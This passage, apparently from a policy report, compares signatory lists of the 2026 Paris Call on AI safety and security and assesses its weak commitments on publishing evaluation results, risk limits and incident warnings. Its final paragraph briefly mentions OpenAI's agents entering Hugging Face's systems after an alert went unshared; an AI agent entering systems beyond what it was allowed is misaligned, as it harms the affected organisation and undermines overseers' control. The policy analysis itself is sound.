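The lists of signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

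The Call's signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository for them. Publishing these findings would fill the largest gap in the OECD questionnaire, which collects descriptions of testing but not results. However, the Call has no format yet, and one that left out question counts, baselines and elicitation would repeat the faults that Reed and colleagues found in system cards.

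The Call sets no common risk limits either. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so one company could stop at a result that another considered acceptable without either breaking its promises. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks effective enforcement.

The signatories commit to information sharing and early warning on incidents, but the detailed wording is weaker. They "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. But they do include "material precursor signals of serious harm", a broader category than the incidents companies must report under EU or Californian law.

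The alert that OpenAI received on 27 June, two weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems, might well count as such a signal. But the Call sets no deadline for warnings and doesn't specify who should receive them, so OpenAI could have kept the alert to itself until August without clearly violating the Call.
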